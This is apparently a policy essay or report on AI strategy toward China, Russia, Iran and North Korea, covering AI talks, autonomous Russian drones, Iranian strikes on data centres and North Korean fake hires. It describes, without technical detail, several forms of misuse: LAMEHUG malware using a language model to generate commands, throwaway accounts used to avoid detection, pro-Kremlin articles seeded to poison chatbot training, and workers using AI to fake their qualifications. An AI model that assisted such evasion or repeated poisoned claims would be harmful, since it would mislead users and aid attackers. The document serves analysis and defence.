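In 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, but not much followed. In May 2026 Xi and Trump met in Beijing and agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, suggested leaving chip exports to separate meetings so that the dispute over them would not sour the AI talks.

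China's commerce ministry announced in September that the first session had taken place, after Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Roytburg reported that the United States had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Trump told the UN General Assembly the same week that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He also claimed that China shared his wish to leave things as they were. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that AI must always remain under human control.

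Trump and Xi agreed at the Washington summit to set up the channel, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, and another round of talks was due in November. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry was more reserved, saying in a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* that it respected the American wording and that all parties could keep discussing the matter.

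In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi again called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

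Xi's language doesn't prove good faith, since China wants looser chip controls and gains support abroad by looking like the responsible power. In July it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Washington has offered talks but refused limits, and neither government has agreed to build anything more slowly.

Aschenbrenner is therefore wrong if he meant that the two countries could agree on nothing, but his argument about cheating is untested. It applies to promises not to develop something, because a country may gain a great deal by secretly breaking one, but not in the same way to warnings about an escaped model or to better methods of testing. Rendall and colleagues would extend such cooperation to research on controlling AI. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action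 links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it did not want an accidental Soviet launch. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence either, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety while keeping the rest of its research secret.

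## Russia as the nearer threat

Aschenbrenner's case for putting China first depends on an AI system that nobody has built. People who put Russia first point to attacks that are already happening, some of which use AI that anyone can download. Their argument has four premises.

1. Russia is at war in Europe and attacks Western states in ways that stop short of open war.
2. It already uses AI in these attacks.
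3. It takes risks that China avoids.
4. It can benefit from AI without building the most advanced models.

Therefore, AI strategy should give priority to Russia, at least in Europe.

KCSI, a British centre for the study of intelligence, comes closest to making the full case that Russia is the nearer threat. It urges defenders to pay less attention to "who builds the best capabilities" and more to "who deploys them most destructively". During the Cold War, the KGB stole Western technology that Soviet industry could not develop. KCSI thinks this method works even better with AI, because spies can download a model instead of having to smuggle it out like a machine tool.

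Others have made parts of the argument for a Russia-first AI strategy. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, argues that American forces must adapt faster whether or not China is officially the main threat, and points to how quickly Russia has changed its weapons in Ukraine. Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, who commands the German army, told a London conference in June 2026 that he was concentrating on equipment available now instead of "what might be possible in five years' time", according to The Straits Times' *Europe rethinks how it fights war as Russian threat looms*. Freuding was talking about buying weapons in general, but a Russia-first AI strategy would apply the same preference to AI.

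### Attacks on Ukraine and its supporters

Hardly anyone disputes that Russia is the nearer threat. *Openbaar jaarverslag 2025* (2026), the public annual report of the Dutch military intelligence service (MIVD), calls Russia the greatest and most direct threat to peace in Europe. The service estimates that about 1.2 million Russian soldiers have been killed, wounded or gone missing since 2022, more than half a million of them dead, against about half a million Ukrainian losses. It also judges that the Russian army is larger and more effective than before the invasion. Russian attacks on 2 December 2026 killed 24 people in Ukraine and injured 90, according to interior ministry figures in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

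Russia also attacks countries that help Ukraine. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) cites a November 2025 explosion on a Polish railway as an example of Russian sabotage. In September 2026 Germany accused Russia of organising an attempted drone attack at Leipzig Airport, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia testing Europe's defenses below threshold of open war, experts say*. Russian hackers have broken into internet-connected cameras, including a few along military routes in the Netherlands, to watch equipment on its way to Ukraine, according to NL Times' *Dutch spy agencies* (2026).

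MIVD found that Russian sabotage in Europe peaked in the summer of 2024 and then declined for reasons it could not explain. It has seen a cautious rise in preparations since the summer of 2025, but no physical sabotage in the Netherlands. In a joint assessment covered in The Record's *Russia stepping up hybrid attacks, preparing for long standoff with West*, the two Dutch intelligence services concluded that many of the breaks in undersea cables in the Baltic were probably accidents caused by dragging anchors or heavy shipping.

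Other incidents did little damage but may have been practice for something worse. The same Dutch assessment describes hackers linked to Russia who got into the controls of a public fountain. UNITED24 Media's *AI-Enhanced Cyberattacks From Russia Pose Growing Threat to Europe, Dutch Intelligence Says* reports that pro-Russian hackers pushed the settings of a small hydropower plant near Gdańsk, Poland, to extreme levels until its generator stopped. UNITED24 is a Ukrainian government outlet, but Polish analysts confirmed that the hackers' video showed real interference.

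The danger to the rest of Europe could increase when the fighting in Ukraine ends. MIVD considers a conventional Russian war against NATO almost out of the question while that fighting continues. But it thinks that, in the circumstances most favourable to Russia, Russia could gather enough forces within a year of the fighting ending to start a regional conflict with NATO.

### Drones that keep going without a pilot

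A pilot usually steers a small attack drone by radio, using video from its camera. Each army jams the other's radio links, so many drones lose contact just before reaching their targets. Some drones avoid this by trailing a long fibre-optic cable, but the cable's weight leaves less capacity for explosives. AI guidance is another way round jamming.

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a cheap Russian drone called Molniya. The pilot chooses a target and locks on to it. Software on the drone then follows that patch of the picture by its contrast and movement, and completes the attack if the radio link fails. The software needs very little computing power because it only has to track the target, without identifying it as a tank or a bus.

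The Molniya drone matters mainly because Russia can make so many. The first version reportedly cost about $300, while the Lancet, an older Russian attack drone with similar abilities, costs about $50,000. In September 2025 Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2 drones and 400 Lancets. At those prices, the Molniyas cost $660,000 in total and the Lancets $20 million. Some Molniyas carry better cameras and satellite links and cost about $5,000, but even 2,200 of those would have cost $11 million. Every mass-produced version now has basic AI guidance.

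Russia has gone further with a drone called V2U, which can choose its own targets. Ukrainian engineers found mobile-network modems in the V2Us they recovered in June and July 2025. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other link to an operator, so there was no signal to jam. Instead they carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer designed for robots, which reportedly ran an image-recognition network called YOLOv5. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat.

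The evidence that V2Us cooperate is less certain. Groups of six or seven fly in formation and regroup after air defences shoot one down. CSIS infers that they may recognise each other by markings on their wings. In May 2025 seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled above it and then attacked. CSIS treats this as the drones' own decision, but V2Us recovered a month later still had modems, so a human operator could have been involved.

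According to UNN, Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States said in December 2026 that Russia was using AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and larger Geran drones against Kyiv. He added that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors. Russia plans to build more Gerans and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 and to add AI to them so they can get past Ukrainian air defences.

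Russia also hunts Ukraine's drones. In August 2024 its defence ministry set up Rubicon, a unit that fights and trains other units. Rubicon's crews shoot down heavy bomber drones and attack the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian pilots need. CSIS attributes much of this success to training, and it is unclear how much AI adds. Ukraine uses AI too, and has collected so much combat video that Britain wants some to train its own military systems, according to The Straits Times' *Europe ‘seriously lagging’ on military AI* (2026). Russia's advantage over Ukraine therefore comes more from numbers than from better AI.

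### AI in hacking and propaganda

In April 2026 the MIVD warned that Russian hackers can work quickly partly because they have automated some of their attacks, including with AI. Hackers automated their work long before language models existed, so the warning does not show how much difference AI has made.

The best-documented case is LAMEHUG, a program that CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, discovered in July 2025. Hackers used compromised email accounts to impersonate ministry officials and sent government offices a file containing the program. According to The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025), the program used Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, to send requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model wrote commands for collecting information about the computer and copying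 documents. The program ran them and sent the results to the hackers.

KCSI mistakenly dates the discovery of LameHug to 2024. CERT-UA received reports of the emails on 10 July 2025 and published its findings on 17 July. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025), CERT-UA attributed the program with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, but did not explain why. Google, which calls the program PromptSteal, also attributed it to Russian military hackers and said it was the first malware it had seen querying a language model during a real operation. MITRE ATT&CK's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods, describes it as the first known malware of its kind.

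Security software often recognises malware by the commands inside it, so malware that asks a model for new commands is harder to recognise. But LAMEHUG's commands were simple enough that any competent hacker could have written them in advance. Google considers this kind of malware nascent, as Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) reported, but is watching the use of an open model closely. Google can suspend hackers who misuse its own Gemini models, but it has no control over a copy of Qwen. Hugging Face could have cut off the hackers' access, but they could then have downloaded the model and run it on one powerful computer.

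KCSI describes reports from Google and OpenAI that Russian state hackers have also used American models for ordinary work, such as researching targets with Gemini and improving malicious Windows software with ChatGPT. Some opened ChatGPT accounts with temporary email addresses and used each account for a single conversation, which made them harder to detect.

AI has also made propaganda easier to produce. Researchers at the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found a network of TikTok accounts spreading AI-generated content against Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, and the ruling party, and encouraging people to join protests. The accounts had 158,556 followers and more than 26.3 million engagements, according to World Finance's *Russia's other AI war*. Sopo Gelava, who studies disinformation at the lab, thinks AI has made these campaigns much easier to expand but has not revolutionised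 them. Translations have improved too, so readers can no longer spot a foreign campaign by its grammar.

High engagement does not show that anyone changed their mind. The figure counts every interaction, so one enthusiastic user can add hundreds to it, and some of the users may not be Moldovan. Moldovan voters kept Sandu's party in power in September 2025 despite an extensive Russian campaign. The evidence shows that AI helps Russia produce more propaganda, but there is much less evidence that it makes the propaganda more effective.

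Another campaign targets chatbots. Pro-Kremlin websites have reportedly published millions of propaganda articles in the hope that search engines will find them and AI developers will train on them. A chatbot might then repeat Russian claims to people who never visit a Russian website. If this works, Russia could influence Western models without having a good model of its own.

### Taking risks that China avoids

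The Record reports that the Dutch services judge Russia to have become more willing since 2024 to cause physical damage and even casualties in Europe. Moscow has also threatened to use nuclear weapons. The U.S. Intelligence Community says Russian intelligence has used the nerve agent Novichok in two assassination attempts since 2018, and Russian forces have used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian troops.

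China's leaders have been more careful about using force than Russia's. The same American assessment found that they had no plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, preferred to gain control of it without fighting, and understood that an invasion could fail. They have also tried to reduce tension with Washington when that helped them. China takes smaller risks, such as using coast guard ships to press its claims against the Philippines, and American agencies call it the most active and persistent cyber threat to US networks. The evidence supports the premise well for violence but only weakly for hacking. China's leaders could become less cautious if they decided that waiting no longer helped them.

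A government's attitude to risk affects how soon it uses new weapons. An autonomous drone that often misidentifies targets is a poor weapon for an army trying hard to avoid killing civilians, but an army that cares less can use it now and improve it with what it learns. CSIS found that Russia has continued to develop the V2U drone despite civilian casualties. Russia may therefore use AI weapons before a more cautious country with better AI does.

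MIVD also sees a real danger that Russia's attacks below the level of war will accidentally escalate into a larger war, because many of the treaties and channels that helped to limit Cold War crises are gone.

### Using other people's AI

Russia's AI strategy identifies the United States and China as the leaders and does not aim to catch up with them. According to CSIS, Russian developers adapt open-weight models, including the Western Llama and Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. Russia can therefore use models only months behind the leading American ones without paying to train them.

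In September 2026, AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026), a joint statement by the Dutch civilian intelligence service and six other public bodies, warned that AI was making cyberattacks larger and more complex. According to Nasz Dziennik's *Holandia / służby specjalne* (2026), the statement stressed that attackers do not need the most advanced models and can use tools that are easy to obtain. The statement was about criminals, but state hackers can use the same tools.

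Russia has also become good at turning cheap inventions into large numbers of weapons. Civilian engineers and volunteers developed the Molniya drone in their workshops, and the state paid for mass production after it had worked in combat. Private drone schools change their courses as tactics change, and soldiers report problems directly to engineers. One volunteer network, Project Archangel, runs training centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine. Formal training is often much worse, and some contract soldiers get only three weeks before they go to the front.

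Russia's official programmes have done less well. Kronshtadt, which makes large long-range drones, has talked for years about autonomy and swarms but has not put such systems into wide use. CSIS finds that simple AI in cheap weapons has been more useful to Russia than these ambitious projects. This supports the claim that Russia does not need frontier AI, at least for the kind of war it is fighting now.

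### What Russia lacks

Russia cannot make the advanced chips that frontier models need, and sanctions limit its access to foreign ones. Its strategy calls for national computing capacity to grow from 0.073 to 1 exaflop, or a billion billion calculations a second, by 2030. Reaching one exaflop would take about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in the high-precision arithmetic used to rank supercomputers, or about 1,000 in the lower-precision arithmetic common in AI. The American company xAI had 100,000 H100s in a single data centre by late 2024.

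Samuel Bendett, an adviser at the American think tank CNA, says that Russia has many good mathematicians and programmers but that hardware has been its weakness since the early Cold War. According to World Finance, Russia now relies on smuggled or Chinese-sourced parts for more advanced systems. The Kremlin is making the problem worse by blocking foreign apps and limiting the tools Russians use to get around censorship, because Russian developers need foreign software and databases.

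Russia's AI models have few users abroad. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, describes GigaChat and similar projects as niche products made mainly for the Russian state. Many specialists have emigrated, and some of the most successful technology companies with Russian founders now operate elsewhere. Nebius, which the founder of the search company Yandex set up in the Netherlands, has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power for AI. Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could get such a contract, because of sanctions and because foreign clients do not want Russian agencies reading their data.

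President Putin has said that Russia's defence and security services must rely only on domestic AI. But V2U depends on an American computer module and LAMEHUG on a Chinese model. This dependence gives other countries some ability to slow Russia down, but that ability is limited because a model Russia has already downloaded will keep working after its developer stops releasing new ones.

Russia's chip shortage limits how widely it can use AI. AI that helps hackers write software can still run on a few computers, and each drone carries its own small computer. But running a million automated researchers would take huge data centres that Russia does not have.

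### Is the danger Russia's AI or its army and spies?

The most obvious objection to a Russia-first AI strategy is that Russia would be dangerous even without AI. It invaded Ukraine with tanks and missiles, and most of its sabotage depends on people it recruits online. The U.S. Intelligence Community considers the most dangerous Russian threat to be a conflict that escalates into direct fighting with the United States, including nuclear exchanges. Russia Matters noted in *US Intel on Russia* (2026) that the community's 2026 assessment gave Russia less attention than the previous one but showed more concern about escalation.

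Supporters of a Russia-first strategy can answer that AI makes Russia's army and spies more effective. If Russia launches 2,200 drones in a month and jamming stops half of them, 1,100 hit something. If AI guidance then lets half of the jammed drones finish their attacks, another 550 get through, which is 50 per cent more hits from the same number of drones. The percentages are invented to illustrate how simple software could make a large difference in a war of this size.

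The reply is convincing about drones but much less so about propaganda or hacking, where nobody has measured AI's effect. It also leaves open what governments should do. If Russian drones can no longer be jammed, Ukraine and its allies need more guns and interceptors to shoot them down. Better AI would help aim those weapons, but governments would be buying them for air defence. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has said drones hit more than 80 per cent of the Russian targets that Ukraine destroys. Drones get only about 2 per cent of European defence budgets, according to Kateryna Mykhalko, quoted in The Kyiv Independent, who runs a German-Ukrainian defence industry group whose members would profit from a larger share. Even so, the case for spending more on drones is stronger than the case for reorganising all of Europe's AI policy around Russia.

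Officials can also use fear of Russia to justify measures that have little to do with the war. E-International Relations' *The Chicken or the Egg* argues that the European Union is securitising AI, with officials citing Ukraine to justify more money and wider powers in defence. The EU plans to spend about 131 billion euros on defence and related fields in its next long-term budget, five times as much as before. A real threat can justify a large budget, but each programme still needs its own justification, since an AI system for tax offices, for example, would not help to stop Russia's Geran drones.

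### Can a weak AI power be the greater danger?

Anyone who accepts Aschenbrenner's forecast can object more simply that Russia cannot build superintelligence first and so cannot gain a decisive advantage. On this view, preparing for Russian drones would be a mistake if it left China free to dominate everyone, because even a large war in Europe would do less harm than a permanent dictatorship over the whole world.

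Russia can do great harm without a decisive advantage. If it attacked NATO, MIVD thinks its aim would be to seize a small amount of territory and split the alliance politically, if necessary by threatening to use nuclear weapons. A few thousand cheap drones unaffected by jamming could help it do this, and the alliance might not recover if its members refused to defend one another. Russia could try this within a few years, while a Chinese bid for decisive advantage is still hypothetical.

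This reply does not settle the question for someone who expects superintelligence very soon, because the choice between the two states then depends on the probabilities and the time horizon, as in the example of States A and B. But the two dangers mostly call for different resources. Sending interceptors to Ukraine does not use up AI researchers, and improving security at American labs does not take drones away from Poland. Governments can often address both dangers, and the two efforts compete most for resources they share, such as officials' attention and defence money.

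Which threat should come first also depends on where a country is. The Netherlands will not build superintelligence before China, but it can protect its ports and the equipment it sends to Ukraine. The United States is far from Russia's short-range drones and has the leading AI companies, and American agencies call China the most capable competitor in AI. The case for putting Russia first in AI strategy is therefore much stronger for the Netherlands than for the United States. Americans still have reasons to care about Russian AI, not least because the United States has troops in Europe.

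### Would stopping Chinese technology weaken Russia more?

Some people who worry about Russia could still favour a China-first strategy, on the ground that China keeps the Russian war effort going. The U.S. Intelligence Community says that Chinese exports of goods with both civilian and military uses help Russia keep producing weapons and give it less reason to accept a cease-fire. China also buys Russian oil and gas. The V2U drone has Chinese motors and batteries, and the LAMEHUG malware used a Chinese model. Pressure on Beijing might therefore do more against Russia than measures aimed directly at Moscow.

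The electronics inside Russian drones complicate this argument. CSIS examined 705 AI-related parts from Russian unmanned systems and found that companies headquartered in the United States supplied more than half, including 69 per cent of the memory, 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors. China's share of all the parts was below 9 per cent. CSIS counted parts by brand, and an American chip may have reached Russia through a reseller in China or elsewhere. The count also leaves out motors and batteries, for which Russia depends much more on Chinese suppliers.

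Pressure on China would help most if aimed at those resellers and at exports of drone parts. The limits on selling advanced chips to China are meant to stop Chinese companies from training frontier models, but V2U needs only a small module made for robots, so a policy could keep Chinese labs a year behind American ones without stopping any Russian drones.

Open-weight models are hard to control for a different reason. If Beijing persuaded its companies to stop releasing weights, Russia would lose future improvements, but it already has Qwen and DeepSeek and could turn to Western models such as Llama and Mistral. Denying Russia new open models would require American and European companies to stop releasing weights too. Russia would indeed be weaker without Chinese help, but a race with China to superintelligence would do very little to end that help. It might even give Beijing a stronger reason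 to keep Russia as a partner.

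## Iran and North Korea as threats to AI and users of it

Russia has little advanced AI of its own, but it has a large army and the world's biggest nuclear arsenal. Iran and North Korea are much weaker, so they are a better test of whether a country has to be good at AI to matter for AI strategy. In 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres. North Korea has been getting its workers hired by foreign companies under false names.

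### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. On 1 March it hit a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage. According to Amazon's log, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*, "objects" struck the building at about 4:30 p.m. local time and started a fire. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence institute RUSI, puts the strikes before sunrise, perhaps because the log gives the time as 4:30 a.m. US Pacific time.

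Late on 2 March Amazon said drones had "directly struck" two of its data centres in the UAE and another had landed near a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and the water used to put out the fires did more damage. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that about 60 AWS services went down. Banking, payment and consumer apps stopped working properly.

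AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of data centres that act as backups for one another. This works when one zone fails, but the strikes took out two of the UAE's three zones at once, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. A customer that kept copies in two of the three zones, chosen at random, would have had a one-in-three chance of losing access to both.

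AWS's Bahrain region fared worse. Drones disrupted it again later in March, and damage to a second zone in April took it completely offline. In September AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Most customers had moved or backed up their data by then. AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

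Iran has also claimed strikes that nobody has confirmed. In April the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, said it had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai and "destroyed" Amazon's in Bahrain, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*. The Bahrain claim has some support, because the country's interior ministry had reported a fire at an unnamed company after an Iranian attack. In July the Guard said it had destroyed the Bahrain site again, but w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation from Amazon, whose Bahrain cloud region had already been offline for about three months.

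### Iran's reasons and its list of targets

The Guard told Iranian state media that it had attacked the data centres to find out how they supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Within two weeks Tasnim, a news agency with ties to the Guard, published a list of about 30 sites that it called "enemy technology infrastructure". Desmarais (2026) reported in *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* that the list included offices as well as data centres, among them Nvidia's engineering centre in Tel Aviv.

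On 31 March Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies and threatened to strike one of their facilities for every assassination in Iran. It accused American technology companies of helping the United States and Israel choose and track the people they killed, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. The list included Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Palantir, but also JP Morgan, Tesla and the Emirati AI company G42.

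The accusation has some basis. RUSI notes that AWS hosts the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the American military, and that Amazon and Google have long-term contracts with the Israeli military. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames Washington for treating investment in Gulf data centres as a test of loyalty and then putting the centres to military use. But RUSI thinks Iran very probably did not know whether the buildings it hit were used for military work. Under the laws of war, an attacker may hit a site with both civilian and military uses only if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians, which is hard to judge without knowing what the computers are used for.

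RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, since its drones were accurate enough to hit such large buildings and it had struck other Gulf targets precisely. RUSI suggests that Iran may have wanted to scare investors away from Gulf states that had promoted themselves as safe, and to make ordinary people feel the war by disrupting their banking and payments. These motives would explain why the Guard's list included a bank and a carmaker better than military necessity does.

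Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang had imagined attacks on data centres as a way to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence, but Iran attacked ordinary cloud services during a war over other issues.

### Building AI in the Gulf

American AI policy had encouraged companies to build in the Gulf, partly to limit the region's ties with China. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In July 2026 the Trump administration let G42 and American companies in the UAE obtain advanced chips without export licences. The policy, meant partly to keep the United States ahead of China, was also putting valuable AI hardware within range of Iranian drones.

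The largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI and Oracle are to run its first phase, Stargate UAE, which will have a capacity of 1 gigawatt and cost $30 billion. A strike that destroyed 1 per cent of that phase would cause $300 million of damage, while most estimates put the price of one of Iran's Shahed drones in the tens of thousands of dollars. In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map purporting to show the site. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra, an air base that hosts American troops and that Iran has repeatedly targeted.

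Reuters' sources said the UAE would probably spread the later phases across the country and might put some data centres underground or inside mountains. Spreading them out would stop one attack from destroying everything, but it would give air defences more places to guard and make it harder to train a single model on all the chips, which have to exchange data constantly.

Air defences can work. WXXI News' *Iran launches a third round of strikes on Bahrain* (2026) reports that Bahrain said on 17 November it had intercepted Iran's third drone attack in five days on American military targets there. But the defences have to keep working for as long as the hostility lasts, and protecting a data centre makes it less profitable. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, calls data centres "soft targets" in EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the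 course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Before the war, Winter-Levy opposed putting American AI in the Gulf because it would make the United States depend on other countries. Aschenbrenner had also opposed it, but he worried more about autocrats controlling the sites than about neighbours bombing them.

So far companies have kept building. EnterpriseAM found no general stoppage across more than $100 billion of major AI projects, although insurance costs had risen sharply. Microsoft announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, though only $2 billion of that was new. The consultant Tahir Gok said that several developers' boards had become more cautious about further investment. The full effect of the strikes will not be clear until companies decide where to build the next generation of data centres.

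In late November Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said attacks on American-owned data centres in the region could start a crisis worse than that of 1929. Experts interviewed by CNN doubted this and thought the Gulf states would suffer more, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026). Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China. If Iran somehow destroyed a tenth of American compute, the United States would still have about eight times as much as China, so Iran can make the American lead more expensive but cannot end it.

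### Iranian hackers and how much they use AI

Iran can also reach data centres in the United States by hacking the utilities that supply them. In November 2023 hackers from the Guard calling themselves CyberAv3ngers broke into control equipment at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced the staff to run the system by hand. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the think tank American Security Project, warns that data centres need large amounts of cooling water and that most of the utilities serving the main clusters are small and have few IT staff. The report does not describe the Aliquippa hackers as using AI.

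Iranian hackers have also attacked companies directly. The U.S. Intelligence Community reports that a group linked to Iran claimed on 11 March 2026 to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company and copied 50 terabytes of data. It also says that Iran's hackers have succeeded against weaker opponents such as Albania but struggled to respond to Israeli cyberattacks in 2025.

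The evidence that Iranian hackers use AI is thin. OpenAI reported in 2025 that they had tried to use language models for phishing emails, malware and influence campaigns. *America's Endangered AI* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay reposted by QOSHE, cites a report by the security company Palo Alto Networks that more than 60 groups aligned with Iran had mobilised after the war began, and that "many" were using AI tools. The essay gives no number for "many" and does not explain what the tools did. That matters because a group that translates phishing emails with a chatbot is much less dangerous than one that uses AI to find unknown flaws in software. Iran's hackers probably do use AI, but nobody has shown that it has made them much more effective.

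### North Korea's hidden employees

North Korea gets its IT workers hired by companies that do not know who they are. A worker typically uses a stolen American identity to apply for a remote programming job. The company posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where an accomplice connects it to the internet so that the worker can control it from abroad. Much of the salary goes to the North Korean government, and some workers also copy company files and demand money to keep them private. In 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, who had kept dozens of these laptops in her Arizona home, to eight and a half years in prison. The scheme brought in more than $17 million from over 300 American companies.

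Chapman's part in the scheme ran from 2020 to 2023, mostly before good chatbots were widely available, so the scheme does not depend on AI. But AI helps at almost every step. In 2024 KnowBe4, a company that trains people to spot online scams, admitted that it had hired a North Korean whose photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. He had passed four video interviews and, because he was using a real American's identity, a background check. Anthropic reported in 2025 that North Korean workers had used its Claude models to invent careers, pass coding tests and then do the work. Some could not write basic code or professional English without Claude. AI therefore lets North Korea use workers who would once have needed years of training, and probably lets each worker hold more jobs.

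The U.S. Intelligence Community says North Korea makes at least $1 billion a year from cryptocurrency thefts and other financial crimes, which pays for its weapons programmes. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The hackers had taken over the computer of a programmer at a company that made Bybit's wallet software. They changed what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so the staff approved a transfer to the hackers. There is little public evidence that AI played an important part in the theft.

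### Why insiders matter to AI companies

The U.S. Intelligence Community warns that North Korea's growing use of insiders threatens even companies with strong defences. Firewalls and passwords are meant to keep outsiders out, but employees already have access. At an AI company, a hired programmer may be able to read the training code or hear colleagues discuss which methods work. The programmer could then pass those methods on in a single phone call, as Aschenbrenner feared.

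Model weights are harder to steal. Anthropic reportedly requires several employees with separate keys to approve access to its most sensitive weights, so a fraudulent hire could not reach them alone. The American Security Project says that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centres, although federal systems on commercial clouds have their own security standards. The KnowBe4 case suggests that paper background checks would not be enough, and that companies should also meet new employees in person before giving them a laptop.

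North Korea has mainly wanted money, so an AI company that hires one of its workers by mistake is most likely to lose wages, source code or a ransom. Nobody has publicly shown that a North Korean worker has taken a leading model's weights. But the U.S. Intelligence Community says the country's hackers also spy to fill gaps in its weapons programmes, and AI research would be an obvious target.

### The fear of a North Korean bioweapon

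In "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner feared that a stolen superintelligence would remove the limits on North Korea's ability to engineer biological weapons. For that to happen, someone would have to build a superintelligence, and North Korea would have to steal it and find enough chips to run it. North Korean scientists would then have to turn its instructions into a working weapon with whatever laboratories and materials they have. Anthropic has shown that North Koreans use AI to get jobs, but this is very little evidence about any of these steps.

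The fear is still reasonable, because the harm would be enormous and a weaker model might already help. North Korea can use an open-weight model without stealing anything, so better security at American labs would not remove the risk. A model would help the programme more if its scientists lack knowledge, because it could explain methods and find mistakes, than if they lack equipment or practice.

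North Korea's leaders would also need a reason to release such a weapon. They already have missiles that can reach the whole of the United States, and a contagious disease could spread back to their own people. However, a disease might be hard to trace, so a government could use it without expecting retaliation. That is a good reason to watch the programme, but it does not make an attack likely.

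### Attacking AI, using it and building it

A state can matter for AI strategy because it attacks AI infrastructure, uses available AI to do harm, or builds frontier AI.

| State | Attacks AI infrastructure | Uses available AI to do harm | Builds frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Yes, Amazon's data centres | Yes, to an unknown extent | No |
| North Korea | No confirmed case | Yes, mainly to get workers hired | No |
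| Russia | No confirmed case | Yes, in drones and malware | No |
| China | Has had hidden access to American utilities | Yes, in hacking | Yes, months behind the United States |

China is the only country in the table with an entry under all three headings. In 2024 American officials said Chinese hackers had kept access to US energy, water and communications networks for at least five years so they could disrupt those networks in a conflict over Taiwan. Data centres depend on them too. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that Chinese hackers were using its models to attack about 30 organisations, with little human help. Someone could therefore put China first without believing that it is racing towards superintelligence.

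Different things limit the harm each country can do. The harm from Iran's attacks depends on how far its drones can fly and how well the target is protected, so a data centre in Ohio is in much less danger than one in Abu Dhabi. Chips limit how fast China can build frontier models. The harm from North Korea's use of AI depends on the best model it can get and on how carefully companies vet the people they hire.

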